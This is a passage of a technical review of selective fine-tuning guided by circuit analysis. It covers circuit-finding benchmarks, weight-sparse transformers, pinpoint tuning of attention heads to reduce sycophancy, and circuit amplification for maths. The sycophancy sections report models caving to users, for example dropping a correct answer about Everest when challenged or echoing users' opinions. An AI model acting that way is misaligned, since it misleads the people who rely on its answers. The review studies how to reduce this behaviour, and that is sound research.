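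Later entries improved on these results. In the shared task that Arad and colleagues describe, one team filtered out unstable edges and got some of the best scores, such as 0.01 on IOI in Qwen-2.5. But it did badly on the colour questions in Llama (0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG). Another team averaged the scores of several methods and did best on the benchmark's other main metric, the area under the faithfulness curve.

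Arora and colleagues then raised the average on that second score to 5.6, against 1.95 for the next best entry. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score only 1, and a circuit can exceed 1 by leaving out components that hold down the right answer, so the higher average does not show a closer match. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that the score depends mostly on very large circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the first score to circuits made of whole components, adding up how close each method came to the full model over 12 combinations of model and task. Out of a possible 12 points, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and the method of Arora and colleagues scored 1.0.

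The ranking also depends on what the circuit is for. Small circuits from Arora and colleagues' method recovered the behaviour better than JuntaLearner's, but removing JuntaLearner's circuits disrupted the target task more and other tasks less. Each method did best on the kind of test that matched its training, in which Arora and colleagues patch everything outside the circuit and JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself.

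### Making circuits cleaner

All these methods search a network whose parts may each serve many purposes. Some researchers try to get parts that serve fewer purposes by dividing up the weights differently, and others by training a different kind of network.

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Each P is an array the same size as W, and the aim is for every input to need only a few of them. If an answer depends only on P₂, removing the others should leave it unchanged. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method of this type. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reported that this method needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical, and introduced a replacement that worked on somewhat larger models, though still toy ones. *Interpreting Language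 Model Parameters* (2026) decomposed the weights of a language model, but says to expect new problems in larger models. The approach is attractive for selective training because each P is already a set of weights, so a developer might be able to train one and freeze the others.

The second approach is to train transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

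They then used learned masks to find the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and removing it severely damaged that performance.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 9 connections. The two neurons and the parts of the head that take part have 41 connections in total, so training those components could affect other behaviour, even with a circuit this small.

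Gao and colleagues used their understanding of another circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit measured how deeply brackets were nested by averaging a signal over all the earlier text, so they expected a long list to dilute the signal and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. It did, and long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models could be explained one by one, which was not true of ordinary models. The main drawback of sparse models is that they are very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also tried training a sparse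 model to imitate an existing ordinary one, with preliminary success.

### From activations to weights

Knowing exactly which components produce a behaviour would not be enough to decide which ones to train. Patching measures how the output depends on an activation while the weights are fixed, but training changes the weights, so a component that does nothing now may become useful during training.

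Suppose a neuron computes h = w·x, where x is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, and w is 0. Its activation is zero on both prompts, so patching it doesn't change the output score. But if the output score rises by 0.5 for every unit of h, increasing w to 1 would raise the score by 0.5 on the clean prompt and lower it by 0.5 on the corrupted one. Patching the trained neuron would then change the score by 1.

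Conversely, a head may have a large effect only because it passes on information that earlier layers computed. If that information is wrong, retraining the head may not fix the mistake.

Chen, Zhu and Wang argue that the problem is worst when the task is new to the model, because there is no existing circuit to find. They try to predict which parts will matter after training by fine-tuning the model briefly on 1% of the data, at 1% of the normal learning rate, and extrapolating from the small changes this causes.

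Once a model has learned a behaviour through fine-tuning, researchers can also compare its weights with the originals. Arora and colleagues adapted their ranking method to do this and find which changes produce the behaviour. This can show which changes to keep or undo, but it requires a fine-tuned model.

Nur'aini and colleagues found this gap in their experiments. They adapted their Indonesian sentiment model to four related languages by training only the heads in the circuit, along with the normalisation layers. In other runs they trained the same number of heads from outside the circuit, which had mattered much less in the knockout tests. Some of those runs reached similar accuracy in the new languages.

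## Can sycophancy be reduced by training only the heads or neurons that produce it?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, even when it is false. Chen, Huang and colleagues tried to reduce it with the whole procedure described so far. They found the attention heads responsible, checked that they mattered, trained only those heads and measured what else changed. They call this supervised pinpoint tuning.

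### The "Are you sure?" test

The test begins with a factual or mathematical question. Whatever the model answers, the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model responds and then gives a final answer. Chen and colleagues computed two scores from only the questions that the model first answered correctly. Confidence is the share of these questions for which the model doesn't admit to a mistake, and truthfulness is the share for which it keeps its correct answer.

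When challenged, Llama-2-13B-Chat admitted to a mistake in 99.92% of cases and gave up the correct answer in 81.11%. For example, it correctly answered that Everest is the highest mountain in the world, then changed its answer to Chimborazo in Ecuador.

Chen and colleagues ranked the heads by path patching, using the pairs of doubting and agreeing prompts mentioned in the previous section. In the agreeing prompt, the user says "I do think that's right. Are you sure?" They compared the model's scores for two possible first words of its reply:

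F = y("Apologies") / (y("Apologies") + y("Yes"))

Here y is the model's raw output score for a word, and F is the apology's share of the two scores. A head's effect is the relative change in F after patching. If F fell from 0.80 to 0.76, the head's effect would be −5%. In Llama-2-13B, one head in the last quarter of the layers had an effect of −5.1%, and one about halfway through the layers had an effect of −3.8%. Only about 4% of heads had a noteworthy effect.

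They then knocked out the top-ranked heads one after another, replacing their outputs with averages from the agreeing prompts. The rate of apologies fell from 100% to 18%, and accuracy after the challenge rose from 30% to at least 40%. These heads clearly contribute to the apologies, but the paper reports no knockout of random heads, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is specific to them.

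The heads also do more than detect doubt. Just before the model replied, the top 64 gave 46% of their attention to the user's challenge, compared with 15% for other heads. The top 64 gave their remaining 54% to the rest of the conversation, so retraining them could also affect how the model uses that text.

### Training 64 heads

Chen and colleagues trained the top 32 heads in models with 7 billion parameters, 64 in those with 13 or 14 billion, and 192 in those with 70 or 72 billion. They froze everything else, including the MLP blocks. The training examples taught the model both to defend correct answers and to admit wrong ones, because a model that never backs down is no more useful than one that always does. They used the same data for full fine-tuning.

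The table shows the results for Llama-2-13B. LoRA was applied to the whole network at rank 16, and the results for random heads are averages over five draws.

| Measure | Before | Full fine-tuning | Pinpoint tuning | LoRA | 64 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 18.89% | 84.06% | 86.72% | 79.66% | 74.05% ± 4.73 |
| Confidence | 0.08% | 61.55% | 71.92% | 70.04% | 60.11% ± 7.37 |
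| First answer correct | 48.96% | 34.27% | 46.99% | – | 49.49% ± 0.36 |
| Answer correct after challenge | 30.34% | 32.12% | 47.55% | – | 45.90% ± 1.44 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 33.89% | 25.32% | 35.48% | 37.91% | – |
| Reasoning (StrategyQA) | 64.24% | 60.92% | 65.33% | 65.98% | – |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 23.17% | 18.29% | 20.73% | – | – |
| KL divergence | – | 0.0476 | 0.0026 | – | – |

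Pinpoint tuning changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text about 18 times less than full fine-tuning did, as measured by KL divergence from the original model. It also kept the model's mathematical and reasoning abilities intact.

The two methods score almost equally on truthfulness, but that score excludes questions the model got wrong at the start. Full fine-tuning made the first answers much worse, so the share of correct answers after the challenge barely rose, from 30.34% before training to 32.12%. Pinpoint tuning raised it to 47.55%, which is a stronger argument for the method than the small difference in truthfulness.

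Full fine-tuning did even more damage in some other models. It cut Mistral-7B's reasoning score from 65.76% to 8.21%, while pinpoint tuning left the score at 66.72%. In Llama-2-70B, full fine-tuning cut the programming score from 37.80% to 8.93%, compared with 36.59% after pinpoint tuning.

By contrast, full fine-tuning changed the Qwen models' mathematics scores by less than one percentage point, and in the two smaller models pinpoint tuning lowered those scores slightly more. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen's original training may have made it more robust. The learning rate is another possible explanation, because they fully fine-tuned the two smaller Qwen models at a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the rate they used for Llama-2 and Mistral. A lower rate might therefore have spared Llama-2 much of the damage, but the paper doesn't report full fine-tuning of Llama-2 at a lower rate.

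### How much did the choice of heads contribute?

The first reason for caution is that LoRA changed the whole network and still preserved mathematics and reasoning at least as well as pinpoint tuning did. A developer who wants only to avoid the damage of full fine-tuning may therefore not need to identify the heads that produce sycophancy. However, pinpoint tuning kept more correct answers under challenge (86.72% against 79.66% for LoRA). Applying LoRA only to the selected heads combined most of the advantages of both methods, with truthfulness of 86.21%, confidence of 86.33% and a mathematics score of 36.92%.

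The random heads also did surprisingly well. Training 64 of them raised truthfulness from 18.89% to 74.05%, more than four fifths of the gain from the selected heads. The selected heads were better by 12.67 points, or 2.7 standard deviations of the random runs. On correct answers after the challenge, however, the advantage was only 1.65 points, about one standard deviation. Chen and colleagues did not report mathematics, reasoning or programming scores for the random heads, so their results can't show whether choosing the right heads improves retention. (Studies of other behaviours disagree about random controls too, as a later section explains.)

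The number of heads mattered a great deal:

| Heads trained | Truthfulness | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top 8 | 37.51% | 23.84% |
| Top 16 | 69.00% | 55.24% |
| Top 32 | 76.77% | 70.23% |
| Top 48 | 83.01% | 70.16% |
| Top 64 | 86.72% | 71.92% |

Training 16 of the best heads worked less well than training 64 random ones. Adding the MLP block with the largest direct effect to the top 64 heads raised confidence to 75.82% but lowered accuracy by more than three points before and after the challenge. Chen and colleagues concluded that training a whole MLP block does more harm than training heads. But an MLP block is much larger than a head, so this is weak evidence about training a few of its neurons.

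After pinpoint tuning, the researchers ran path patching again. The effect of the head about halfway up the network had fallen from 3.77% to 0.64%, and the other four strongest heads also had less influence. Training had evidently changed the mechanism they had found, at least for this kind of prompt.

### Little transfer to other tests

The weakest result came from a different test of sycophancy, an earlier set of questions by Perez and colleagues. The user gives an opinion before asking about language research, philosophy or politics. The score is how often the model picks the answer that matches the user's view, so lower is better.

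| Questions | Before | Full fine-tuning | Pinpoint tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language research | 85.67% | 81.99% | 83.99% |
| Philosophy | 95.04% | 94.32% | 94.14% |
| Politics | 70.09% | 66.33% | 66.25% |
| Average | 83.46% | 80.73% | 81.29% |

Truthfulness rose by more than 65 points on the original test, but the average improved by less than three points here. Chen and colleagues take these small improvements as evidence that the training generalises, but a model that had learned to withstand "Are you sure?" still agreed with the user's stated opinion about four times in five. Full fine-tuning transferred just as poorly, so the narrow choice of heads can't be the main cause. More likely, the training transferred poorly because its data contained only one kind of pressure.

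### Training MLP positions instead

O'Brien and colleagues tried to correct sycophancy in Gemma-2 models by training only the MLP weights tied to about 3% of vector positions. They selected these positions with a sparse autoencoder and a probe, as described in the previous section.

To create training data, O'Brien and colleagues had Google's Gemini answer questions with and without pressure from a user's false belief. In one example, the user says that an expert panel has identified the German Die Brücke artists as Impressionists, and Gemini agrees. The researchers then paired the answers given without pressure with reworded versions of the pressuring prompts, so that the model being trained would learn to answer as if the pressure were absent. The dataset has 20,000 prompts, and they used about 1,200 of them to train the probe.

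The loss has three terms:

L = L_answer + α · KL + β · H

L_answer rewards the desired answer, and H measures how uncertain the model's predictions are. The KL term penalises movement away from the original model's outputs, which is also the purpose of L_keep in the general objective at the start. A mask set the gradient to zero for every unselected weight. However, the AdamW optimizer applies weight decay, which can shrink even masked weights, and the paper describes no step that restores them. Training may therefore have changed weights outside the selected 3%.

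As a baseline, they also applied pinpoint tuning to the top 48 attention heads of each model. The table gives results for both model sizes. Lower is better in every row except the last. The first three rows use the same questions from Perez and colleagues as before, and the next four use Syco-Bench, a set of tests.

| Test | 2B, before | 2B, pinpoint | 2B, MLP positions | 9B, before | 9B, pinpoint | 9B, MLP positions |
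|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language research | 91.26% | 89.81% | 50.00% | 98.59% | 98.69% | 83.36% |
| Philosophy | 90.35% | 90.41% | 50.15% | 98.71% | 99.34% | 60.81% |
| Politics | 50.22% | 50.12% | 79.60% | 74.20% | 73.95% | 86.13% |
| Siding with the user over a friend | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 1.21 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Mirroring the user's position | 4.39 | 4.34 | 2.68 | 4.25 | 3.64 | 1.80 |
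| Favouring an idea because it is the user's | 0.53 | −0.04 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Accepting delusions | 2.90 | 2.50 | 3.30 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 3.43 |
| Open-ended questions, sycophantic cases | 37.04% | 37.04% | 37.04% | 33.33% | 33.33% | 44.44% |
| Open-ended questions, neutral cases | 69.23% | 69.23% | 61.54% | 69.23% | 69.23% | 69.23% |

Both models became much less likely to choose the user's view on language research and philosophy, and both mirrored the user less. On politics, both became more likely to agree with the user, with the 2B model's rate of agreement rising from 50.22% to 79.60%. The paper's text lists politics among the tests on which sycophancy fell, but its tables show that it rose. Both models also accepted more delusions.

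The 2B model's scores of about 50% are also ambiguous. A model that ignores the user's opinion would score about 50% on a balanced two-option test, but so would one that always picked the first option. Accuracy on ordinary questions would help distinguish the two. O'Brien and colleagues reported neither this nor any other measure of general ability, although they give preserving that ability as one reason for training so few weights. They do warn that training only a few neurons can easily go too far and cause severe forgetting.

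The sparse autoencoder was not clearly necessary either. When O'Brien and colleagues selected positions with a probe on the model's raw activations, the 9B model did better on all the Syco-Bench tests except siding with the user, where it scored 0.64 instead of 0.42. Politics again got worse in both models, reaching 86.41% in the 2B and 92.18% in the 9B. This happened with both ways of selecting positions, so the cause may be the training data or something else the runs shared. The paper includes no run with random positions and no full fine-tuning on the same data, so the effect of the selection can't be separated from that of the data.

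### Why the pinpoint baseline did so badly

Pinpoint tuning hardly changed the Gemma models' scores on the questions from Perez and colleagues. This doesn't show that attention heads are the wrong place to intervene, because the methods compared differed in the kind of pressure the models learned to resist as well as in the parts trained. O'Brien and colleagues trained the heads on data from the original "Are you sure?" pipeline, but trained the MLP positions on their own prompts, in which users assert false beliefs. They also left out the "Are you sure?" test. In the original experiments, pinpoint tuning had done well on that test but had made little difference to scores on the questions from Perez and colleagues.

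Some independent evidence suggests that heads matter more than MLP blocks for "Are you sure?" reversals. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on several parts of Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B to predict whether the model would abandon a correct answer. They then steered the models by adding a vector to the activations while the model ran, without changing any weights. The vector pointed in the direction that the probe associated with keeping the correct answer.

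| Where they steered | Gemma-3, answers abandoned | Llama-3.2, answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

A probe on Gemma's MLP activations predicted reversals with up to 97.3% accuracy, but steering those activations made reversals slightly more common. This is another case where a part of the network predicts a behaviour without giving much control over it. The influential heads were mostly in the middle layers and attended closely to the user's disagreement, like those Chen and colleagues found by path patching.

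### The 2026 rerun

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, reran pinpoint tuning as a baseline for their own method, which uses reinforcement learning with the Bayesian Truth Serum. This scoring rule rewards an answer for being more common in a group than the group predicted. The group consists of answers sampled from the model, so the method needs no correct answers to train on.

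They used SmolLM3-3B and 1,000 true-or-false questions, 100 of which they kept for the final test. They asked each question once by itself and once after a user stated an opinion that supported the wrong answer. They measured sycophancy as the share of questions on which the opinion changed the model's answer.

To find the heads, they ran path patching on 128 training questions and selected 32 of the model's 576 heads. Their knockout check included the control that the original lacked, setting 32 random heads to zero. The sycophantic answer's share of the score, F, was 0.4299 with the selected heads set to zero and 0.5925 with the random heads set to zero. The selected heads therefore contributed more to the sycophantic answer than the random ones. The paper doesn't report F for the intact model, so the size of each reduction is unknown.

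Mytsyk and colleagues then trained LoRA adapters confined to those heads. They masked the gradients of all other adapter entries and reset those entries to zero after every step, because AdamW can otherwise change them. They trained on 1,600 examples, made up of 800 questions, each with and without the opinion. For another baseline, which drew on earlier synthetic-data work by Wei and colleagues, they trained LoRA adapters on all the heads with the same examples.

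They tested every model with two prompts. The one used in training asked only for an answer. The other also asked the model to predict what percentage of people would answer "true".

| Prompt and measure | Before | 32 selected heads | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only: changed by the opinion | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Answer only: correct with the opinion | 77% | 96% | 99% |
| Answer only: correct without it | 97% | 99% | 98% |
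| Answer and prediction: changed by the opinion | 26.6% | 19.0% | 2.0% |
| Answer and prediction: correct with the opinion | 73% | 61% | 95% |
| Answer and prediction: correct without it | 91% | 76% | 97% |

With the training prompt, pinpoint tuning nearly eliminated the effect of the user's opinion. With the other prompt, the reduction in sycophancy was not statistically significant, and the model gave more wrong answers than before training, even when the user gave no opinion. Every answer from the tuned model was readable, so formatting errors can't explain the extra wrong answers.

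Mytsyk and colleagues attribute the failure to tuning only 32 heads on a single instruction format. The single format can't be the whole explanation, since training all the heads on the same examples worked well with both prompts. The small number of heads may have been the problem, but the selected heads were also trained at twice the learning rate and only through their query and output matrices, whereas the other run also trained keys and values. Each method had only one training run, and none trained 32 random heads. The result is still a warning that confining an update to a few heads doesn't necessarily confine the damage. The tests covered only true-or-false questions, so they don't show what happened to the model's other abilities.

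### One behaviour or several?

All three studies greatly reduced sycophancy on at least one test by training a few percent of the heads or MLP positions. In each study, the improvement failed to carry over to some other test: stated opinions in the original study, politics and delusions in the Gemma models, and a slightly different prompt in SmolLM3. Only Chen and colleagues used standard tests to measure how well the models kept their general abilities. Training only the selected heads preserved those abilities far better than full fine-tuning did, but no better than LoRA.

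One reason for the uneven results may be that "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that a model can agree with users without praising them, and vice versa. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that models also have different internal representations for sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim when the model can give the right answer), genuine agreement with a true claim, and exaggerated praise.

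Subtracting the average activation without a behaviour from the average activation with it gives a direction for that behaviour in the residual stream. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic agreement and for agreement with true claims were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout. In this model and two others, steering along any one direction mainly changed the corresponding behaviour. In principle, training could therefore reduce sycophantic agreement without making the model reject true claims, but it might not reduce praise.

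Resisting pressure also seems different from knowing the facts. When Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma-3 along a previously identified "truthful" direction, its answers became more accurate, but it abandoned correct ones about as often as before.

But separate directions don't imply separate heads. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) removed 96 heads one at a time and compared the effects on three modes of sycophancy. It found 26 heads that affected one mode at least 1.5 times as much as the others. The other two modes had no such heads, and some of the most influential heads affected all three. Three of these could also substitute for one another, so training only one might change little. The ten most important heads together accounted for only 1.6–4.4% of the effect of whole layers. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists attention heads, steering directions and late layers among the places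 where researchers have located sycophancy, so the answer depends partly on the method and on the form of sycophancy tested.

The forms of sycophancy thus appear to be distinct behaviours that rely on some of the same components. This could explain why training the right heads on one form does so little to reduce another. A head's matrices can carry many signals, and the gradient changes mainly those that the training examples activate. Training on "Are you sure?" examples could therefore weaken the signal a shared head carries about a user's doubts while leaving its signal about the user's political opinions in place.

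## Can a skill be strengthened by training only its circuit?

Prakash and colleagues tried to strengthen a behaviour, mathematical reasoning, whereas the sycophancy experiments were designed to weaken one. Their method, Constructive Circuit Amplification (CCA), trains only the attention heads and MLP neurons that push a model towards correct solutions. They assume that a model that solves a problem on some attempts and fails on others already has a sound mechanism for solving it, but that competing mechanisms sometimes override it. If so, training only has to strengthen the sound mechanism.

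### Finding the token where a solution goes wrong

Researchers usually look for a circuit at a single token, the model's answer. A written solution has many tokens, so they must first choose which one to study. Prakash and colleagues start with one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. They generate one solution by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, and then sample with some randomness to find another with the opposite outcome. If they find none, they drop the problem.

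One problem concerns 67 fourth graders, 38 of whom are girls. Gemma-2-9B solves it with greedy decoding, but one of its sampled solutions is wrong. The two solutions first differ after the words "38 are girls", where one has a comma and the other a full stop. The prefix method, the simpler of two search methods, selects this first difference. But the punctuation doesn't cause the error, because the model still reaches the right answer if it continues greedily from the full stop.

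The branching method looks for the token that changes the outcome. It gives the model the beginning of the wrong solution, lets the model finish greedily, and checks the answer. It then repeats this with one more token of the wrong solution each time.

| Last words given to the model | Answer after greedy completion |
|---|---|
| "38 are girls." | Right |
| "6 girls were absent, but" | Right |
| "6 girls were absent, but no" | Wrong |

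The decisive token is "no", and the correct continuation at this point begins with "the". When the greedy solution is the wrong one, the search is instead for the first token of the sampled solution that leads the model to the right answer. Each problem supplies a piece of text, a desired next token and an undesired one. The search takes much more computation than the prefix method because the model has to complete a solution for every token tested.

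### From doubled activations to trained weights

Prakash and colleagues then use these token pairs to train the mask described earlier, which doubles the outputs of selected components. Roughly, a component stays in the mask if doubling its output raises the desired token's score relative to the undesired token's by more than the sparsity penalty λ.

After this, they stop doubling anything and train the selected components' weights with the loss

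L = −(score of desired token − score of undesired token)

They take 50 gradient steps, each computed on the whole dataset. The loss has no minimum, because the score difference can always grow, and no L_keep term to protect other behaviour. To avoid overtraining, they test the model at intervals on 400 validation problems and keep the most accurate version.

The problems come from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of 100 school mathematics templates with 50 versions of each. The test set contains 20 versions of every template. For training, the researchers used other versions of those templates on which the model scored below 80%. The test therefore measures whether the model can solve new versions of familiar templates, and gives little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of problem.

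### The token mattered more than the mask

As a control, Prakash and colleagues trained on the same token pairs without the mask, so that any component could change. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 test problems. The CCA results are averages over three random seeds.

| Model | Before | Prefix, mask | Prefix, no mask | Branching, mask | Branching, no mask | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 84.8% | 84.9% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
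| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 44.0% | 50.2% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 76.8% | 76.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 77.2% | 77.7% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% |

Much of the improvement came from finding the decisive token. Switching from the prefix method to the branching method raised accuracy by between 1.8 and 8.5 points in all four models, with and without the mask. With the branching data, adding the mask changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.6 points, about as much as the results varied between seeds. With the prefix data, the mask lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy by more than six points.

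The comparison with LoRA is less informative because the training data differed as well as the parts trained. LoRA trained on the ordinary training problems instead of the token pairs. It did better than CCA in two models and worse in the other two. Its results were also very sensitive to the learning rate. In Gemma-2-9B it reached 85.0% at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, but only 79.3% at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 66.8% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Five of the eight rates left that model worse at mathematics than before training.

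### How small was the selected part?

With the branching data, the mask selected 0.17% of components in Gemma-2-9B, 1.59% in Gemma-2-2B, 0.44% in OLMo-2-13B and 0.25% in OLMo-2-7B. These percentages understate the size of the update, because an attention head and a single neuron each count as one component.

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with eight query heads each. On average, the mask selected about 180 of the 208 query heads, 75 of the 104 key heads and 61 of the 104 value heads. It selected fewer than 4,000 of about 240,000 neurons. Each of these heads has about 590,000 weights and each neuron about 7,000, so the selected components contain roughly 8% of the model's weights. By the same calculation, the 0.17% of components selected in Gemma-2-9B, which include about half of its query heads, contain nearly 7% of its weights.

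The selection was also unstable in Gemma-2-9B. The mask included 649 neurons on average, with a spread of 449 across runs. This instability makes it harder to regard the selected components as the model's circuit for mathematics.

### What happened to other abilities

The mask might still be worthwhile if it protects abilities that the training was not meant to change. Prakash and colleagues tested knowledge of the humanities and of science and technology (two parts of MMLU), trivia (TriviaQA) and resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points. The CCA results use the branching data.

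| Model and training | Humanities | Science and technology | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, mask | +0.2 | +0.8 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, no mask | +0.2 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, LoRA | +0.3 | +0.5 | +1.9 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, mask | 0.0 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no mask | +0.3 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, LoRA | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
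| OLMo-2-13B, mask | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| OLMo-2-13B, no mask | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| OLMo-2-13B, LoRA | +0.4 | +0.2 | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B, mask | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B, no mask | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 | +2.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B, LoRA | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

With the branching data, no score fell by more than 0.6 points, whether or not the researchers used the mask. Fifty training steps on such a narrow objective apparently did little harm even when every component could change, so the mask had little damage to prevent.

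The mask had a clearer benefit with the prefix data in the Gemma models. Gemma-2-9B lost 4.0 points on TriviaQA without the mask and 0.4 with it. Gemma-2-2B lost 1.3 points without the mask and gained 0.8 with it, but the mask also eliminated most of that model's improvement in mathematics. The mask may therefore be most useful when the training signal is poor. None of these tests covers programming or long conversations, where side effects might be larger.

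### Would other components have done as well?

The run without a mask shows the effect of unrestricted training. Prakash and colleagues did not also train a random selection of components of the same size, so we can't tell whether it mattered which components were trained.

In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) ran this kind of control inside LoRA adapters. They froze the matrix A and trained only a fixed number of entries in B, chosen either at random or by the size of their average gradient. An entry whose gradient is +1 on one example and −1 on another scores zero because the gradients cancel.

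They compared supervised training, in which the model learns from given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for its own answers.

| Model, training and test | Before | Random entries | Chosen entries | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised, average of seven tests | 53.0% | 61.6% | 61.9% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning, GSM8K | 9.5% | 9.8% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
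| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning, MATH-500 | 53.6% | 55.2% | 74.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reinforcement learning, GSM8K | 82.9% | 83.4% | 86.2% | 86.4% |

The choice of which entries to train hardly mattered in the supervised run but was decisive for reinforcement learning in the Qwen base models. Sehanobish and Lovering attribute this to how consistent the gradients are. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised gradients at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 on mathematics data, so almost any entry could make steady progress. With reinforcement learning, the similarity was only 0.04, and most entries were pushed back and forth.

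CCA resembles the supervised case because it has a fixed desired token for each problem and uses the whole dataset at every step. This similarity may explain why the mask added so little accuracy, and it suggests that a random selection might also have done well. But the two methods select very different things, so this is a guess until someone runs CCA with a random selection as a control.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained half of the attention heads by reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B scored 56.9% on mathematics problems when they trained the half with the largest gradients, compared with 53.3% for a random half, 50.8% for the half with the smallest gradients and 58.2% for full training. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the random half did best, at 38.6%, compared with 36.7% for the half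 with the largest gradients. Training even the worst-performing half improved both models.

The parts that improve a skill when trained need not be specific to it either. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that were highly active on every kind of task they tried. They count each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention. They found 90 such neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and switching these off reduced the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual problems to zero. They report that training only such neurons improved mathematical reasoning more than full fine-tuning did, with better retention. A gain in mathematics from training a few components is therefore weak evidence that those components form a circuit for mathematics.

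Even a correctly identified circuit may be hard to train. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-410M, on several subjects and then copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the original. For biomedical questions and for a broad test of knowledge, copying the activations of just five components recovered more than 90% of the improvement in the likelihood of correct answers. Asiaee also trained LoRA adapters of equal size in different places and found that their performance did not depend on location alone.

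A bound in the same paper explains why the two can come apart:

error of local adapter ≤ error of fine-tuned model + c · (patching gap + training gap)

The patching gap is how far the original model still is from the fine-tuned one after activations are copied into it. The training gap is how closely the adapter can match those copied activations using its own weights. The term c is a constant. Finding the right components reduces the patching gap but doesn't guarantee that the training gap is small.

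### More capacity where connections change

Prakash and colleagues worked with models that could already solve many of the problems. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, studied tasks that a model mostly fails before training. Pythia-1.4B, for example, correctly answered 18.3% of addition and subtraction problems with numbers up to 300. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, used EAP-IG to find a circuit at each of several checkpoints, and compared the circuits' nodes (components) and edges.

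Most nodes persisted, but the edges changed two to three times as much as the nodes, relative to the number of each in the initial circuit. Some of this difference comes from how circuits are counted. If training replaces nine of a head's ten edges in a circuit, the head still counts as a node. Even so, the result shows that a circuit can keep most of its components while the way they work together changes.

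Since a developer can't train an edge directly, Wang and colleagues add up the edge changes in each layer and select the five layers with the largest totals. Their method, CircuitLoRA, gives those layers adapters of rank 32 and all other layers adapters of rank 8. In the table, "random layers" means the same ranks, but with the five rank-32 layers chosen at random.

| Task | Before | LoRA, rank 16 | Random layers | CircuitLoRA | Full fine-tuning |
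|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 78.4% | 77.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| Number sequences | 15.7% | 83.4% | 81.7% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
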